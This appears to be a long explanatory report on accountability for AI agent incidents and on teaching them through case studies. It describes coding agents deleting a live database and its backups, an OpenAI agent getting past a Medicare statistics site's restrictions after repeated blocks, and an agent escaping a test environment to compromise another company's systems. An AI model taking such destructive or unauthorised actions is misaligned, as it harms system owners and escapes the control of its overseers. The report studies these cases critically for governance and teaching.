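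Amazon responded differently from Replit. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour disruption of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes.

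Amazon is partly right, because an engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. But the permissions explain only how the agent could delete it, not why it chose to when a smaller repair might have worked. "User error" also leaves out whoever designed a system in which one person's permissions were enough. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. These safeguards change how the organisation works, which suggests that the problem went beyond one user. Without such changes, blaming the user could easily turn an engineer into a moral crumple zone.

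### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

PocketOS's founder learned of the deletion within minutes, but Services Australia didn't find out for almost three months that an agent had entered its system. The agency runs a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending got past the site's restrictions and accessed public and non-public files.

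Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) adds when ministers found out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
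| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency informs the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Several problems contributed to this 97-day delay. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. For at least another 29, its security team knew but didn't tell Services Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from the agency to the prime minister's office, and five more to announce it.

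The way OpenAI reported the breach also slowed the response. It emailed an address for members of the public to report security weaknesses, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* asks people to report weaknesses as soon as possible but doesn't permit them to test its systems. A public inbox suits an outsider who has spotted a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already used the weakness to get in, so a call to a senior security official would have been more appropriate. Albanese told reporters that he had objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox when he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

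The consequences appear to have been limited. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor because the data consisted of aggregated statistics and the agent had accessed no individual's medical records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the system "has not been in any way compromised". On the same day, Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server and that this needed further investigation. Officials give such early assurances before checks are complete, although the assurances may turn out to be right.

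### What a duty to notify would change

In Bovens's terms, Australia had to build a forum before it could hold OpenAI to account. Crane could question Railway as a paying customer, but Services Australia had never bought the agent that entered its website, so it had no contract to rely on. The government set up a taskforce to review the incident and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. A parliamentary committee questioned the company in October. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described new internal measures. The company had already admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better".

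The taskforce's findings are in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Officials judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but considered its cooperation since then constructive. They recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering incidents like this one and other misaligned behaviour by AI.

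The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled, although the review only recommended that the government consider it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the planned regulator would come with "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

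A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within three days of learning about the breach, the agency would have known by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before that would have stayed the same. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it a reason not to look hard for incidents, so lawmakers would need to combine it with a duty to monitor agents.

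The rule would also have to specify who receives the report and what it contains. "A model found a vulnerability in your website" and "our agent entered your website without permission and read these files" could both describe this incident, but only the second makes the urgency obvious.

Government agencies can also be slow to report incidents. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia itself reported 165 data breaches to Australia's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. Those were different kinds of incident and don't excuse OpenAI, but they suggest that organisations often report late when left to decide how urgent the matter is.

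Australia is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It would presumably punish a company for not taking adequate precautions. Prosecutors might then avoid the difficulty Ohm described to the US Senate, that hacking laws require someone to have intended the access. They would still have to show what precautions were adequate, which is hard for a technology whose behaviour surprises its developers.

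### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI had announced another breach before it told Australia about this one. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the company reported on 21 July 2026 that an agent had escaped a closed test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its security team found the Australian breach after that incident, in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

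OpenAI had a record of what its agent did in June, but nobody acted on it until someone went looking. There may have been an earlier chance to intervene. Before the agent entered the Medicare site, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. Albanese also described repeated blocks on its requests. IMDA recommends alerts for repeated failed attempts to use a tool, and an alert that paused the agent then might have prevented the breach.

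A warning may reach a researcher who lacks the authority to stop an expensive training run and never reach the manager who has it. The deployer should therefore send alerts to whoever it has authorised to halt the agent, and let that person act on suspicion alone. Restarting the agent is a separate decision that makes sense to give to someone whose work isn't waiting for the results. Otherwise, a team with a deadline could treat the pause as a technical fault and switch the agent back on.

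The Australian government had a similar problem with information. Services Australia's security team treated OpenAI's email as a report of a weakness and spent several days confirming and fixing it, as its procedures presumably required. PM&C's reviewers found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, not for this new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early enough. The technical staff had the facts, but it took someone with a different job to recognise that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government website.

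At a retailer, for example, the payment team might see a few odd refunds, the warehouse might notice missing parcels and the help desk might receive complaints. Each team has a minor problem, but one person who regularly sees all three reports would have a much better chance of tracing the problems to the agent.

### What incident counts can show

A few well-documented cases can't show whether failures are becoming more common. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of AI systems in use or the number of tasks they carried out. If use tripled over the same period, for example, incidents per use fell by almost half (1.55 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.52).

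The total covers many kinds of AI incidents, including fake videos, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. It also includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. The Medicare breach couldn't have appeared in any public count before September, and similar breaches may remain undiscovered. PocketOS's case was more visible than most because Crane's post attracted millions of views. As journalists take more interest in agents, the count could rise even if agents become safer.

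An entry can also omit information that matters for deciding who was responsible. The database groups several news reports about the PocketOS deletion under one entry, number 1469. It lists Crane as the deployer, and its page on Cursor lists that company as the developer. These labels describe their roles but don't establish who was at fault.

Summaries may become outdated too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in another incident monitor, is dated 27 April and refers to "significant data loss", although Crane had reported the recovery the day before. The AI Incident Database's entry does mention that Railway helped recover the data. Anyone counting permanent losses would have to follow up every case.

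Such collections are more useful for finding patterns. After reading about Replit and PocketOS, a deployer would know to ask whether its agent can reach live data from a test environment, and whether anyone has recently restored a backup. The deployer can answer both questions without knowing how many other companies have had the same problem.

### The argument over "rogue agents"

People who describe these incidents often call the agent "rogue". Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had deleted PocketOS's database. He also said that somebody had given the agent a token with full permissions, and that it had used an old part of Railway's API that lacked the delay. Both conditions resulted from human decisions, one of them at Cooper's own company.

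The OECD monitor's entry, parts of which an AI wrote, similarly attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Ferguson, the FTC chairman, objects to this sort of language because he thinks it helps companies avoid liability. The Medicare case gives his argument some support. Albanese's government called OpenAI's agent "rogue", but the agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products, and people at OpenAI had decided to let it use the internet without them. They might have had good reasons, but people are less likely to ask about those reasons when a description starts with the agent's misbehaviour.

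The opposing argument is that some of this behaviour was unexpected. Nobody at PocketOS told the agent to delete a volume, and OpenAI's researchers asked for information about medical spending, not a break-in. In both cases, it would be inaccurate to treat the agent as a tool that did what it was told. PM&C's reviewers expect advanced AI to keep behaving in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control", even for the companies that develop it. If they are right, careful deployers will sometimes have accidents they couldn't have foreseen, and it would be unfair to assume negligence.

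Thompson's standard for ignorance settles much of this disagreement, because it depends only on whether people should have expected this kind of mistake. The Replit deletion had received wide publicity nine months earlier, so PocketOS, Cursor and Railway all had reason to expect that some agent would eventually delete a live database. That was enough to justify keeping an independent backup and making deletions reversible, even without knowing why an agent might delete the data.

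OpenAI has a somewhat better claim to have been surprised, because the Medicare breach came a month before it announced the Hugging Face incident, though PM&C's reviewers noted that people had been warning of such incidents for months. But surprise doesn't excuse the 29 days that passed after OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, because by then the breach was known and only people could decide when to tell Australia.

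The word "rogue" is therefore most defensible when it is reserved for an agent that did something outside its task that nobody had requested. Writers of incident reports could avoid the word by describing the action and the access that made it possible. For PocketOS, the report might read: "While fixing a login problem, the agent deleted the live database, which nobody had asked it to do. It used a token that PocketOS had left in a file, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately." This is longer than "a rogue agent deleted the database", but it names two companies that readers can question.

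## How case studies are written and taught

Business schools have long used case studies to give students practice at making decisions without knowing how they will turn out. A manager deciding whether to stop requiring human approval for an agent's actions is in that position, whereas anyone reading an incident report knows from the start that something went wrong.

### The case method

According to Harvard Business School's *Case Method Teaching*, a teaching case presents the background and the information that the decision-makers had at the time, then ends at the point where they had to choose.

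Harvard Business School's *Learning by the Case Method* advises students to form their own recommendations first, then refine their thinking in discussion groups without trying to reach a consensus. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same order to people who review agents' proposals. In class, the instructor leads the discussion with questions, and participation counts toward students' grades.

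Ivey Publishing's *How to Think Like a Case Writer*, which draws on conversations with best-selling case writers, recommends building competing priorities and incomplete information into a case, so that students have to defend a choice under pressure. Leaving out facts works if the decision-maker really lacked them. The retailer's manager can't know how many mistakes the refund agent will make next month, but could quickly find out whether the payment tool checks that an item was returned. If the case leaves out that detail, students have to guess at something the manager could have checked.

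The instructor also gets a teaching note. Kane and Madden (2014), in *Guidelines for Writing a Teaching Note*, list its usual contents: a synopsis, learning objectives, preparation questions, a timed discussion plan, a board plan and suggestions for wrapping up. They advise against questions that only test recall of the facts. A question such as "How many refunds did the agent pay during the trial?" has one answer and leaves nothing to discuss. With "Would you switch off approvals below £100 on the strength of that trial?", students have to make a decision, even if they think they know too little to do so.

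### Turning an incident report into a case

The title of the OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS reveals what the agent deleted and how long it took. A student who has read it will see every detail leading up to the deletion as a warning. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that you would have predicted it. *Improving Learning through Interactive Case Studies*, a paper on industrial safety, suggests that companies may keep repeating old accidents because people reading about them get caught up in wondering how those involved missed such obvious signs.

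The writer therefore has to choose a moment before the failure and a person to follow. In its guide, NASA (2015) advises writers to decide early whose story it is and which events to leave out. A case about the PocketOS deletion could follow the company's founder, or a product manager at Railway who must decide whether to promote a new connection for agents while the API still deletes data instantly. For the Medicare breach, a good protagonist would be a member of OpenAI's security team who has just documented the breach and has to decide whom to tell.

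Ivey Publishing's *Case Writing Resources* gives a checklist for describing the decision in a case: what it is, who makes it, by when, why it matters and what the options are. In a case about a decision by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the writer would leave out the deletion, the agent's "confession", Crane's criticism of his suppliers and Railway's repairs, because they all came after the decision. The writer would keep the stray token but describe it only as Crane understood it at the time.

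A teaching case also follows a different order from an incident timeline, which usually runs forward from the first fault. *Writing a Teaching Case*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, suggests an introduction, background, development and action, with any epilogue kept separate. It advises writing as if the events were happening now.

Turning an incident report into a case study takes more than cutting and reordering, because reports often omit the reasons for taking the risk. Perhaps a customer was waiting for a repair, or checking the company's stored passwords would have taken two days. Without such pressures, the cautious option appears to have no downside, so everyone chooses it and the discussion ends quickly. The writer has to interview the people involved to learn about these pressures, or invent some and disclose that they are invented.

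Writers should also work from first-hand accounts. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to PocketOS's live environment. In Crane's first-hand account, nobody made that decision, so students would debate a choice that never arose if their case were based on the retelling.

Instructors differ on whether to reveal how a case ended. Columbia University's *Case Method for Teachers* leaves the choice to them, and argues that the frustration of not knowing can help people learn about decisions. That may suit a degree course, but employees who will soon supervise a similar agent should probably be told how the failure happened and what fixed it.

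### Courses and published cases

Several university courses use real failures and tell students the outcome from the start. In an assignment at Calvin University, students find a documented case of an AI agent or automated system causing harm, and write 150 to 250 words on what tools the system had, where the failure occurred and who should be responsible. They then reply to two classmates with a remedy more specific than "add more testing". This makes students argue about responsibility, which is missing from many discussions of AI failures. But students have to identify "the failure point", and those who looked for only one in the PocketOS case would miss most of what went wrong.

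Kong (2026), in *From Incident to Insight*, describes a 75-minute class at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Groups of three or four students pick an entry from the AI Incident Database and investigate it for 15 minutes. They then spend another 15 working out which stage of the system's life the failure came from, such as data preparation or monitoring after launch. The last 35 minutes are for presentations. Kong found the time short and some incidents too technical, and students had only public reports to work from. Choosing one well-documented incident for the whole class would help with all three problems, but students would not be able to compare different failures.

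*Teaching Responsible AI* describes Narayan's course at the National University of Singapore, which starts from a failure and then teaches the technical method that addresses it. For example, students learn how people could be identified in supposedly anonymous Netflix data, and then learn about differential privacy, a mathematical technique for limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person. The course didn't have students build a system, and they wanted more coding.

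*A.I. & Accountability*, a case study from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, covers the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other" and finally as a bicycle, and began to brake one second before impact. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. Students consider whether responsibility lies with the driver, Uber, its engineers, its safety managers or the officials who allowed the tests.

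The Uber crash case is excellent for teaching moral crumple zones, since the driver had the dull job of watching a system that usually worked. Students get less practice at preventing a death, because they learn of the crash in the second paragraph. A teacher could add a decision by asking them to play an Uber safety manager who, months before the crash, has to choose how to keep test drivers attentive.

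The Army Cyber Institute at West Point publishes cases that put the reader in the decision-maker's position. In *Driving Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, 2025), the reader advises a fictional maker of self-driving cars. During a simulation, a deer runs in front of a car travelling downhill at 60 miles an hour, with another vehicle close behind in the next lane. The emergency system can swerve right, slow slightly or swerve left, and each option may injure somebody. The system rejects all three options and halts, so the car hits the deer without slowing.

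For deployers, the more useful lesson is that the designers never chose what would happen if the system couldn't reach a decision, though students could easily spend the hour arguing about whom the car should endanger. Taking no action is a sensible default for a refund agent, but in a moving car it was worse than one of the options the system had rejected.

Recent business-school cases do put managers in front of a decision about agents:

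- In IMD's *Your company (and your life) in the hands of an AI agent?*, the chief information officer of a parcel company must persuade its executive committee to adopt agents. He has diabetes, and that morning he received an AI-powered insulin pump, so he has just been through the same doubts himself.
- Boyd and Raz, in *Boardy AI*, set their case in Canada in 2025. Students weigh up the strategy of a business whose AI introduces people to each other in venture capital, where introductions depend on trust.
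- Asia Case Research Centre's *Beyond Chatbots* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong, follows the founder of a video-game studio who has to decide which tasks to give to agents.

Their published learning objectives cover strategy, persuasion and the choice of tasks, but not who must approve an agent's actions or explain its mistakes. IMD's case also makes the protagonist an advocate, so students practise answering objections more than judging whether they are right. An instructor could reverse this by making each student a committee member with the power to refuse. Ivey Publishing's *AI in Case Teaching* (2026) features ten cases on AI, including *Boardy AI*, with subjects such as governance at PepsiCo and a deepfake scandal.

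### Cases inside organisations

NASA has long written cases about its own projects. Its *Learning with Case Studies* (2013) defines a case as a narrative of actual events that lets people discuss a problem and make "virtual" decisions about it. A NASA guide (2023) describes staff using cases in workshops, conferences and training programmes. NASA also warns that people can misuse a case if they study it in isolation. For example, a retailer that studied only the PocketOS case might protect its backups but never check whether its agent refuses valid refunds.

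Software companies often write a post-mortem after a failure, and many try to keep it free of blame. The people involved describe what they saw and why their actions made sense at the time, and their managers agree not to punish honest mistakes. The company hopes this will lead people to mention common shortcuts that they wouldn't admit to at a disciplinary hearing.

Writing without blame takes care with language. Adaptive Capacity Labs calls counterfactual reasoning a trap in accident investigation, and gives the example of an air crash report that dwells on what the pilots "did not" do. Similarly, "PocketOS did not check the token's permissions" is true but doesn't explain why keeping the token seemed harmless. Asking what would have prevented the deletion still helps in choosing repairs.

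Abdelwahab's post for Railway partly follows this approach. He explains, without making anyone look careless, that the API carried out deletions immediately because customers' automated scripts relied on it to do what they requested. He leaves out the delay before the recovery, which an internal post-mortem should also cover.

Protecting people from punishment conflicts with Bovens's view that accountability requires possible consequences. One solution is to protect individuals who speak honestly while the organisation still answers to its customers and regulators. Managers would handle deliberate misconduct separately. This depends on trust, which engineers would probably lose if one of them were sacked over something they had volunteered.

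A tabletop exercise lets an organisation practise before anything fails. The people who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one while a facilitator feeds them new information. At the retailer, it might begin at 9:00 with twelve complaints about refunds going to the wrong accounts. At 9:20 finance reports that payments have doubled. The facilitator then asks who may stop the agent, and the only person with access turns out to be on a flight. Services Australia could run a similar exercise starting with a vague email in its public inbox. The discussion doesn't test whether the stop button works, so someone should also press it in a test environment.

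Reviewers need a different kind of practice. The retailer could collect 40 old refund requests, some of them invalid, and have each clerk decide on them before seeing the correct answers. The invalid requests should include both obvious ones and convincing ones, such as a complete form for an item that was never returned. Discussing the requests that several clerks missed would show whether the clerks need more training or the screen hides the relevant fact.

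Some organisations simply circulate accounts of failures as warnings. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, follows its stories with advice on policies, monitoring and ownership. Such an article takes a few minutes to read and reaches many people, but it doesn't require them to make any decisions about the cases.

### An illustrative lesson on PocketOS

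The following 75-minute lesson is an illustration, and no school is known to have taught it. It uses facts from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* and Abdelwahab's reply, but the deadline and the three options are invented. The first handout changes the company's name because students who searched for PocketOS would easily find out how the case ended.

| Minutes | Activity |
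|---|---|
| 0–12 | Students read the first handout on paper and write down a decision and a reason |
| 12–17 | They vote, and the teacher records the result on the board |
| 17–37 | The class discusses questions 1 and 2 |
| 37–42 | Students read the second handout, which describes the deletion |
| 42–57 | Small groups fill in the table of responsibilities |
| 57–69 | The class compares tables and discusses questions 3 and 4 |
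| 69–75 | The teacher reveals what happened next |

The first handout is set on Thursday afternoon. A small company makes booking software for car rental firms, some of which can't operate without it. An engineer wants a coding agent to do a routine job in the test environment on Friday. Students also learn that:

- The agent runs on the most capable model the company could buy, and has two sets of written rules against destructive actions, one from the coding tool's maker and one from the company.
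- The maker advertises guardrails for live systems, but in December one of its staff acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent can do.
- A file unrelated to the job contains a token that the company created for managing web domains.
- The hosting company provides backups. Its documentation, attached as an exhibit, includes a sentence warning that wiping a volume deletes them all.
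- Another company's agent deleted a live database the previous July.

The founder must decide by five o'clock whether to let the agent start as planned, have the engineer approve every command, or postpone the job until Monday. Postponing would give someone time to search for stored passwords and tokens and to make a backup with a different company. The engineer says a customer is waiting for the work.

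The teacher asks four questions:

1. What would you do, and what one fact would change your mind?
2. How much does the second set of written rules reduce the risk?
3. The agent's request contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number, but nothing to indicate whether the data was live. Would you have approved it?
4. It is Saturday morning, and people are arriving to collect cars. Who should explain the missing bookings to the rental firms, and what can that person honestly tell them?

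The first two come before the second handout and the others after it. Groups fill in this table between them:

| What happened | Who could have changed it by Thursday? | What did they know then? | Who owes an explanation, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could read the token | | | |
| The token could delete data | | | |
| The deletion took effect at once | | | |
| The backups disappeared too | | | |
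| Rental firms had no recent bookings | | | |

The third column is there to limit hindsight. Some students will write that the founder knew the backups were unsafe, because the sentence was in the documentation. Others will object that nobody reads every page. The teacher can ask how many of the students noticed the sentence in the exhibit before they voted.

Finally, the teacher gives the real names and reveals Railway's offsite copies, the recovery and the new delay on deletions. The teacher then asks which row is missing from the table. Students should notice that it has no row for the day-long wait before the recovery. If time allows, the class can also discuss whether the good outcome makes Thursday's riskiest option any wiser. It doesn't, because the founder couldn't have counted on copies he didn't know about.

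### Students who prepare with AI

The lesson gives students nothing to read beforehand because many would have a chatbot do the reading. Frost (2026) says in *A Manifesto For Case Method Teaching In The AI Era* that a student with a current AI tool can produce a competent case analysis in 20 minutes, often a more comprehensive one than they could produce alone in three hours. Such students arrive "with positions rather than questions". The discussion becomes a series of polished statements, and nobody tries out a half-formed idea and revises it.

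Frost, who has taught cases for over three decades at Ivey Business School in Canada, blames the way schools produce and distribute cases rather than the case method. A case can cost more than $10,000 to develop, so publishers want one that many teachers can reuse for years. Such a case has to be complete and make sense to someone reading alone, which also makes it well suited to pasting into a chatbot. Frost writes that Ivey has tested what AI can do with a case, but he gives no results, and he bases his account of changed classrooms on experience.

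He complained earlier that most case protagonists are senior executives making big strategic decisions, although graduates will mostly make operational ones in the middle of an organisation. This matters for agents because few cases would put a student in the position of the clerk with 300 refunds to approve before lunch.

Frost wants schools to stop having students prepare from a complete case, but leaves the details for later. Grushka-Cockayne and Stevenin (2026) propose a more specific approach in *Pedagogy Under Pressure*. Students would receive only the context and question characters played by AI, such as a chief executive under pressure and a finance chief with a tight budget. They would build the case from what they find out, and teachers would assess the quality of their questions. Poets&Quants reports that Harvard Business School already uses AI avatars of chief executives in case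 discussions.

This would suit a case about an agent, because finding out what a token can do is a large part of the job. But a model playing Railway's chief executive might make an admission the real one never made. Fictional characters, a fixed list of facts and a transcript for the teacher would reduce that risk.

*From Chalkboard to Chatbot* (2026), Ivey Business School's review of 14 AI learning tools, also favours interactive cases that give students no document to paste into a chatbot. It recommends keeping "productive friction", the effort students need to make to learn much, and suggests closed-book assessments and discussions without devices. None of the tools reproduced a well-run class discussion. Ivey sells cases and built seven of the tools as pilots, so it has an interest in both traditional cases and the tools that might replace them.

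Paper handouts in class are cheaper than any of this, but students can read only a short case in twelve minutes, and the time limit puts slow readers and people working in a second language at a disadvantage. A teacher could let students read the technical background at home, with whatever help they like, and hand out only the decision in class.

### Classes in which everyone has the same training

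A class of engineers may discuss the PocketOS token at length without asking what the company owes its customers. Goetze (2026), in *Simulating Interdisciplinary Ethics in the Engineering Business through an AI Startup Game*, attributes this problem to classes in which most students come from one discipline. He recalls the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, when a senior manager at the company that made its rockets told the vice president of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat", and the vice president then voted to launch.

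Goetze also objects that ordinary cases are static, because nothing changes when students make a choice. He addressed both problems in a workshop at Cornell University in September 2025. Half of the 20 students came from engineering or computing and the rest from fields such as law and business. Groups of four or five, each including a facilitator, acted as a team at JinnAI, a fictional chatbot company.

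Each group makes three decisions. It chooses a product, either a study aid or a guide to regulations for small businesses, and then a language model to run it. Finally, it decides how to respond to protesters, whose complaints depend on the earlier choices and how they turned out. After each discussion, someone rolls two dice. A total of six or less leads to a bad outcome, such as businesses being fined because the chatbot misled them. Seven or more leads to a good one, and ten or more also earns the group a token that adds two to the next roll.

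The dice show players that a reasonable decision can turn out badly, which incident reports obscure. Two dice total six or less in 15 of 36 combinations, so without a token a group has a 42% chance of a bad outcome whatever it chooses. Careful groups therefore do no better than careless ones, which is the game's main weakness for teaching risk management. A version about agents could add two to the roll of any group that had paid for an independent backup. Only a roll of four or less would then end badly, which happens in 6 of 36 combinations, or 17%, so players would see that a precaution improves the odds without guaranteeing the result.

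The mixture of disciplines came from Goetze's recruiting, not from the rules of the game, since drawing a card marked "lawyer" doesn't teach an engineer the law. Companies can mix disciplines more easily, because a retailer can bring together a refund clerk, a warehouse supervisor, an engineer and someone from the legal team without asking a university to change its timetable.

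## Whether teaching with case studies works

A teacher can see whether a case leads to a good discussion, but not whether the students will supervise an agent better afterwards. Studies of teaching about AI harms mostly rely on people's own descriptions of their understanding and attitudes. There is stronger evidence from older fields such as medicine, where studies have used comparison groups and marked exams. However, supervising an agent is a different skill from the ones tested in those studies.

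### Two classes about AI harms

*Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops that New York University (NYU) ran for Meta employees. A pilot in early 2022 had four one-hour sessions. About 20 people came to the first, but many had dropped out by the last. Participants asked for more cases, more discussion and examples closer to their own work. In early 2023, NYU twice ran a revised version with two two-hour sessions, in which participants spent half the time on cases in small groups.

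One case was about software that determines who sees housing adverts, and the other was about software that removes toxic comments. Groups listed the people affected, the benefits and harms for each, and ways to reduce the harms. Some had a handout that made the software look good, while others had a critical one. Finally, participants wrote cases from their own experience, on subjects such as insurance claims.

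Before the workshops, 38 people, including engineers, designers, project managers and legal advisers, rated their understanding of responsible AI. Only 16 also completed the survey afterwards. Their average rating rose from 4.84 to 6.94, and all said they were motivated to apply what they had learned.

Those 16 had started at almost the same level as the full group, which averaged 4.88. But just over half of the participants returned for the second session, and anyone who found the first one useless had little reason to come back or fill in a survey. If the other 22 gained nothing, the average gain for all 38 was about 0.9 points instead of 2.1 (16 × 2.1 ÷ 38). The study had no test and no comparison group, so a four-hour lecture might have worked just as well.

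In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari studied the first session of a graduate elective on AI and society at Carnegie Mellon University, in which 36 students used public incident reports. The instructor sent them to different pages of the database, each listing ten incidents, so that they wouldn't all read the newest ones. Each student chose an incident and noted who was responsible, whom it harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

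Thirty students answered questionnaires before and after the class. Two-thirds said the activity had increased their motivation to take the course, and nobody reported a decrease. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value for AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the 20 without it. People with different backgrounds may learn different things from the same incidents, though the groups were too small to establish this.

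Feffer and colleagues suspect that the shift reflects what was in the database. It held many reports of self-driving car accidents and other malfunctions, and those responsible had usually faced no serious consequences. A collection of biased lending decisions might have pushed students towards fairness instead. The study had no control group, and two of the three researchers taught the course, so students may have felt obliged to be positive. Most students still believed that engineers had a crucial role in preventing harm, but the activity didn't give them a better idea of how to do it.

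About a third of the students did not rate the database as easy to use, and students wanted its editors to review reports faster. Nearly two weeks later, the class's reports were still waiting for review. Many links submitted without a full report had been waiting for one to two years. The researchers suggested using software to prioritise reports and flag duplicates, with people making the final decisions. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) later addressed how to match new reports to incidents already in the database.

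Nobody appears to have repeated either study. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) summarises the Carnegie Mellon research as having positively influenced students' understanding and sense of urgency, but wrongly describes the graduate course as an undergraduate one. The summary also omits that the finding is based on 30 students, with no control group.

### What people did two months later

Other researchers at Carnegie Mellon came closer to measuring behaviour at work. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach people who regard responsible AI (RAI) as paperwork. They used a language model to write short stories about harm that each participant's own project might cause. Some stories came from a simple prompt, while others, called "sticky" stories, were designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, maintenance software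 delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

Twenty-nine people first listed possible harms without reading any stories. The researchers then randomly assigned each person either ordinary or "sticky" stories for a second list. People with ordinary stories spent 8.3 minutes on the second list and added an average of 0.31 new categories of harm. Those with sticky stories spent 16.6 minutes and added 1.38.

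Because the assignment was random, the stories probably caused the difference. Participants spent some of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories and one worked through five in 31 minutes. A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better, and the study didn't measure whether the added harms were likely to happen.

Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on data labels and more expert review. None of the three who had read ordinary stories described a concrete change to a project, although one had shared ideas with a responsible AI team. Nahar and colleagues say that nine replies are too few for statistical conclusions. People who had changed nothing were probably less likely to reply, and nobody checked the reported changes.

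No published study seems to have counted how many permissions people set or errors they caught after learning from case studies about AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, found that practitioners still have limited training and few tools suited to their daily work, so there may have been little training for researchers to evaluate.

### Evidence from medicine and ethics training

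*A meta-analysis of the influence of case method and lecture teaching* (2024) combines the results of 22 studies. The case method improved knowledge and skills more than lectures did, but had no significant effect on motivation or attitudes. The lack of a significant effect on motivation casts some doubt on the NYU and Carnegie Mellon studies, which report improvements in motivation but did not test knowledge or skills.

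Medical schools have tested teaching with case studies most thoroughly. The table shows results from *Multidimensional evaluation of teaching strategies for pharmacology based on a comprehensive analysis*, which covers 21,269 students, and from *The effectiveness of problem-based learning compared with lecture-based learning in surgical education*. In problem-based learning, a related method, students start from a problem and work out what they need to learn to solve it. Every row compares a method with lectures, and the last column gives the 95% interval.

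| Subject and method | Test | Average difference from lectures | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology, cases | Theory | 4.7 points higher | 2.7 to 6.7 higher |
| Pharmacology, cases | Practical | 7.0 points higher | 0.9 lower to 15.0 higher |
| Pharmacology, cases and problem-based learning | Practical | 10.7 points higher | 3.0 to 18.5 higher |
| Surgery, problem-based learning | Theory | 0.19 standard deviations lower | 0.71 lower to 0.33 higher |
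| Surgery, problem-based learning | Clinical competence | 0.81 standard deviations higher | 0.12 to 1.49 higher |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.81 standard deviations means that the average student taught with problems did better than about 79% of those taught with lectures. But results varied so much between the surgical studies that the average poorly predicts the gain from any one course.

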